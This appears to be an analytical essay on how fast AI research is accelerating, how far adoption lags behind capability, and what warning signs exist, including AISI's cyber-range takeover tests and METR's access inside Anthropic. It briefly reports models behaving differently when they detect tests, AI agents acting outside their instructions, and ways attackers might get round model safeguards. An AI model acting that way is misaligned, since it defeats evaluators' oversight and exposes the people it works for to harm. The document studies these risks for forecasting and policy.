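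The formula can underestimate the pace of progress because it holds the mix of work fixed. If code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers may test ideas in simulation before using scarce computing time, or find other ways to avoid the slow steps. The formula can also overestimate the pace, because later discoveries may be harder than earlier ones.

Cotra uses a different model to work out how much AI must already be helping Anthropic's researchers. AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while computing still contributes 1, better methods must contribute 3, so researchers must improve them three times as fast.

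Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in which case progress on methods is proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the pace requires nine (3²) times the labour. Cotra's full range is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easy ideas researchers have already used up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such reports deserve little weight, because METR found in its May review that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

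A tenfold gain in labour also looks high next to Anthropic's own measure, by which Claude leads 26% of work. Even if that work took no human time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold gain. This is possible, since Claude collaborates on most of that 74%, but it would be a very large speedup for work that people still direct. The needed gain would be smaller if AI accounted for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

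Under Cotra's assumptions, computing can also strongly limit automated research. If AI raised effective research labour a hundredfold and computing grew no faster than before, methods would improve ten times as fast. Total progress would rise from 2 units a year to 11, or 5.5 times the old pace. If experiments and labour can't substitute for each other at all, the extra labour would add nothing once every chip was in use.

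Lorica reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks. The strongest public evidence that compute doesn't tightly limit progress is that progress accelerated more than the growth in training compute can explain. The pace only roughly doubled, however, so this isn't evidence that compute would also allow a tenfold increase.

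### Does AI progress still need customers?

AI companies spend heavily on computing for research, and revenue from customers pays for much of it. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue lets a company buy more computing, which helps it build better models to sell.

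The strongest link between deployment and capability is the revenue that pays for computing, but that revenue doesn't require wide deployment. Revenue has grown much faster than the share of businesses using AI, so much of the increase probably comes from customers who use AI heavily. A few thousand software companies that hand large projects to AI agents could bring in more money than a million firms with a handful of chatbot subscriptions. Investors can also pay for computing years before customers do, if they expect demand to follow.

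*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, discusses how computing power could become concentrated. Companies that earn more from each chip can outbid others for new ones. As AI gets better at AI research, these companies may also move chips from serving customers to training models. That would make AI progress depend less on deployment for a while, though a company that served fewer customers would eventually have less money for chips.

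Slow deployment would therefore limit capability most if disappointing revenue led investors to stop paying for growth in computing. In the example with 2 units of progress a year, halting that growth would immediately remove 1 unit. Researchers would also have no additional computing for experiments, which would slow their own work.

Some skills may require practice in real workplaces, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the "normal technology" essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with them about superintelligence but accepts part of this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

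An AI company can always use its models in its own workplace, where they can learn from thousands of research projects, including the failures. They can't learn there how a nurse calms a frightened patient or how a builder deals with a damp wall. The need for practice on real work is therefore a weak limit on AI research, but it could be a strong one on AI that does every kind of work. A very capable automated researcher might find methods that need much less practice, but nobody has shown this yet.

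### What did forecasters say in November 2026?

Several prominent forecasts appeared in the weeks after METR published its assessment on November 5.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | November 10 | AI will keep improving quickly, but human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 13 | AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
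| Ege Erdil | November 27 | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 27 | More than a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but had changed position within about three months. The main reason was mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2026. Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking important new questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs such questions less, because companies care mainly about whether a new method trains a better model.

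Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improvement seriously, but they doubt that success on checkable problems predicts success on open-ended research. They plan to test AI agents regularly on long, messy tasks, which would give early evidence either way. The rejected research papers from their first tests are weak evidence about progress inside AI companies, because a reviewer wants an original and well-argued paper, while a company can use an unoriginal method that makes training 5% cheaper. But some methods can be shown to work only in a large and expensive training run, so AI research is harder to check than a mathematical proof.

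Patel's forecast is also compatible with that of Kapoor's group. AI could match every human expert by 2030, as Patel expects, and organisations could still take decades to change around it, as Kapoor's group expects. They would disagree only about how much such an AI could speed up that change.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about capability itself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a debate in which an intelligence explosion meant one that produced AI more competent than any human expert. Both debaters thought the difference between a 20% chance of this and a chance above 50% was not huge, and that either was high enough to require a serious plan.

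Their forecasts for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If a laundry robot first works in 2027 and the lag is 13 years, the shortest estimated earlier for physical work, then by 2040 half of the laundries that could use the robot would be using it routinely. Erdil's median date for the automation of *everything* is also 2040, so that forecast requires much shorter lags than factories have had with robots so far.

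## Does the lag give more warning, or less?

The lag gives years of warning before harms that can happen only after most workplaces adopt AI, such as widespread job loss, but little or none before harms that one attacker or one AI company can cause alone. It can even shorten warning time (the time between a recognisable sign of a danger or disruption and the event itself), because people who judge AI by what it does at work see abilities that may be a year or more out of date.

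### Two readings of the same delay

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the lag gives more warning. In their view, AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so a public demonstration leaves time for firms, lawmakers and individuals to decide how to use the technology. Each of them can slow or change its use.

Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and repair harms that nobody foresaw, because AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities. They point to a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo predicted the technology of the following years very accurately but got its social effects mostly wrong. When they wrote in 2025, AI had not manipulated elections, as many people had expected it soon would, but chatbots' flattery had fed some users' delusions, which few people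 had expected.

Self-driving cars fit this reading well. California withdrew Cruise's permits when robotaxis were still rare, so a dangerous fault affected few people.

On the alarming reading, the lag gives less warning because people wait for visible effects, which trail capability. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect of AI on jobs or productivity over three years. A minister who relied on such results would have had little reason to act in 2026, even though AI was proving famous theorems. Specialists can also be late to recognize what AI can do. Mowshowitz notes that before METR's own team investigated Anthropic, it had not expected AI to accelerate research much.

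But people do sometimes act before any harm is visible. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Under both readings, harm usually requires some deployment, but the two readings differ on how much. A hospital may take years to put an AI system into routine use, while an attacker only has to run a model to deploy it.

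### How far behind is a late observer?

If time horizons double every T months, an observer whose information is d months old sees systems with a horizon smaller than the current one by a factor of

2^(d/T)

The table uses the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured, and a current horizon of 27 hours.

| Age of the information | Current horizon is longer by a factor of | Horizon the observer sees |
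|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 years | 102 | 16 minutes |

An observer who is one year late therefore sees a horizon about a tenth as long as the current one, and an observer who is two years late sees one about a hundredth as long.

This delay reduces warning time. Suppose some danger begins when models reach a horizon of 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. Getting there from 27 hours takes 5.2 doublings, or 19 months. Someone who follows the tests has 19 months to prepare. Someone who learns of the 27-hour models a year late has 7 months, and someone who learns of them two years late does so 5 months after the danger has begun.

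The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time has changed in the recent past. Going back 20 months from November 2026 at this rate gives a horizon of 34 minutes, but METR's estimate for March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons were doubling more slowly then, and METR has since changed its tasks. If the recent pace holds, the two-year row is therefore a better guide to what someone would miss by late 2028 than to what late observers have missed so far.

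Uncertainty about how long the tasks take people matters less. ErnestScribbler found that it changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would put the one-year factor between 8 and 13. METR may have timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could distort the trend, but this possible bias remains untested.

The calculation also depends on time horizons measuring the ability that matters. Epoch AI found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. If horizons on messy work double every 7 months, an observer who is a year late is behind by a factor of 3.3. Naam argues that growth on real research tasks has been much slower than the benchmarks imply. A horizon ten times as long also doesn't make a model ten times as useful or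 dangerous.

The formula can't sensibly be extended over decades. Ten years at this pace would multiply the horizon by about 10 billion, to almost 150 million years of full-time work. No person could complete such a task, so METR could not time anyone doing it, and the measure would have lost its meaning long before then. Growth also depends on money, chips and electricity, none of which can increase forever.

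The lag misleads people when they assume that the AI in their workplace is about as good as AI gets. If they know that their evidence is a year old and roughly how fast AI is improving, they can correct for the delay.

### Can delayed uses all start at once?

A long lag produces a capability overhang, a set of abilities that existing systems have but people don't yet use. How suddenly people start using them depends on whether the same obstacle is delaying the different uses.

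Suppose AI could settle 60 kinds of insurance claim. If each kind has its own obstacle, such as a missing database, insurers might remove five obstacles a year and automate all 60 kinds in 12 years. They and their regulators would learn from problems with the first five how to handle the rest. But if a single law requires a person to decide every claim, insurers can't automate any kind until the law changes. They can then start on all 60 at once, without those early lessons.

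After a shared obstacle is removed, firms still face others. An insurer that has prepared nothing would still have to install the system, train staff and sign contracts, so its use of AI would grow slowly even after the law changed. The jump would be sharpest at firms where AI already does the work and a person only approves it, because they can move from assistance to automation by switching off the approval step.

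Reliability can be a shared obstacle in the same way, because one general model does many kinds of work. A new version that makes far fewer mistakes could become reliable enough for accounting, customer service and contract review within the same month. Robots have less of this overhang. A better arm still needs a different gripper, fixture and program for each job, so the obstacles have to be removed one factory at a time.

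National robot data show no such jumps. Robot density rose smoothly in Tani's six economies, and the share of German plants with robots grew by three percentage points in four years. AI use among American businesses has also risen steadily, except when the survey's wording changed.

Smaller jumps have happened. Use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models rose once OpenAI chose the model automatically. The ability was already available, so this was an overhang, though an unusually easy one to release because a single company controlled the obstacle. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads also jumped, to about 26% in six months, but this is weaker evidence. Anthropic's models improved during those months, so the jump may have come from new abilities rather than an overhang.

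So far, overhangs have closed suddenly within single products, and possibly within one company, but not across an economy. This doesn't rule out a larger jump, because few firms have yet had systems reliable enough to make it worth removing the approval step.

### Which dangers skip the lag?

An attacker who uses AI to break into computer networks avoids most of the obstacles that slow down a firm. The attacker needs no integrator, staff training or regulator's approval, and can often try again after a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

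1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success, in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that this would take about 20 hours of human work.

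No firm would let a system that fails 70% of the time run its payroll, but an attacker with the same failure rate has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 97% chance in ten. Defenders would lower these odds, because they might notice a failed attempt and fix the weakness it targeted.

By December, two OpenAI models had reliably taken over AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

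If a system succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs, the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars shows with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is at least 78%. That rate would be far too low for most office work that nobody checks, but it is more than an attacker needs.

Eight months separated the two results. Most firms take longer than that to install a new software system.

The tests do not show that anyone with a chatbot could do this. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards, steal a model, or wait for a developer to publish an equally capable one whose safeguards anyone could remove. But Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI to help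 with real cyberattacks.

A second company can also reach the same ability quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model became the second to complete the small network. AISI sees such skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, so a company may build a model that is good at attacks without setting out to.

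Defenders can recover only part of the attacker's head start. A software supplier can use AI to find a flaw and send the fix to all its customers at once, but each customer still has to install it. A hospital with old equipment may be unable to do so without replacing something else. After the April test, AISI advised organisations to apply security updates regularly, control who has access and keep good logs. Firms have to deploy all of these measures, so those that are slow to do so stay exposed for longer.

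Other kinds of misuse have longer delays. Someone using AI to make a biological weapon would still need materials and laboratory work, and there is no good public data on how much time those steps would add.

AI companies can also cause harm with models they have not yet released. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (October 2026), a Ukrainian news report, noted that cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had become public every week or two since late August. AI companies were running some of these agents themselves. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against such accidents.

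### Does the lag give workers time?

Job loss is the clearest case in which the lag gives more warning, because an employer has to install a system and trust it before it can replace anyone. The earlier estimates put the lag at five years or more for office work with legal liability, though it could be as short as one year for software work.

Employers can also shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and loses 10% each year to retirement and other jobs. If AI lets it stop replacing the people who leave, it will have 59 staff after five years.

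Only people who already have jobs get those five years of warning. A graduate hoping to join the firm finds no openings in the first year, which matches the early American evidence on young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Someone starting a four-year degree needs to know what hiring will be like four years later, so a five-year lag leaves them little time to change course.

### Which signs come first?

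The signs of a coming change differ in timing by years. The timings below are rough judgments based on the cases described earlier.

| Sign | When it usually appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | From shortly before a model's release to a few months after | Real work is messier than the tests |
| Internal use at AI companies | Months to years before similar use elsewhere | Companies decide what to publish |
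| Pilots | A year or more before routine use | Firms rarely publicise failures |
| Adoption surveys | During the spread, within weeks of each survey | They count light use and automation together |
| Productivity data | Often five years or more after installation | Many other things affect productivity |

Capability tests give earlier warning when they award partial credit. AISI's small-network test had 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Someone who counted only complete takeovers would have seen no progress until April, although the average number of steps completed was already rising.

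Developers can also test models before release. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said preliminary tests could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. That level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

But tests can go out of date before anyone uses them. AISI spent five months designing and building its hardest network, and the new models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to last much longer. Forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Over a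 year, the first rate implies growth by a factor of 2.8 and the second 5.9. Newer models then exceeded the second estimate too.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could have a dangerous ability that testers miss.

At the other end of the table, productivity data can be misleading. While firms are reorganising around AI, during the dip of the J-curve, the data could lead a government to conclude that AI does not work.

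Early signs also produce more false alarms. Anyone who took the first Unimate as a sign that robots would soon replace nearly all factory workers would still have been wrong sixty years later. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. One way to ease it is to take cheap, reversible steps after a capability test, such as updating security software, and leave expensive ones until pilots or surveys show that use is spreading.

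Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in the lag, but they also want earlier signs. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents pass the level of ability needed for large effects in a particular field, though they don't think reaching that level is always enough to produce those effects.

### What can outsiders see inside AI companies?

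Internal data give the earliest warning of faster AI research, but until recently almost nobody outside the companies saw them. Anthropic's acceleration became public in stages in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz notes that a document published with Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Cotra reports that in early November Anthropic warned investors, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI a plausible cause. Within days of the filing, and about six weeks after the Opus 5.5 document, METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times.

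Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

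Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model designs. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic could instead redact anything that was not already public, and it said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work.

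Even full access did not settle how much AI had accelerated the company's research. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

Outside review also takes time. METR's review of the risks from Anthropic's July 15 models came out 16 weeks later, on November 5. That is slightly longer than time horizons take to double.

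Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can abandon a pledge more easily than it can ignore a law. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. One is California, whose law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The reports and summaries go to state officials, so the public may learn of a problem much later.

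Outsiders can see far more about self-driving cars because federal rules require companies to report crashes. This let IIHS check Waymo's safety claims without Waymo's help. Nobody outside Anthropic can independently check its 26% figure, which is public only because the company chose to publish it.
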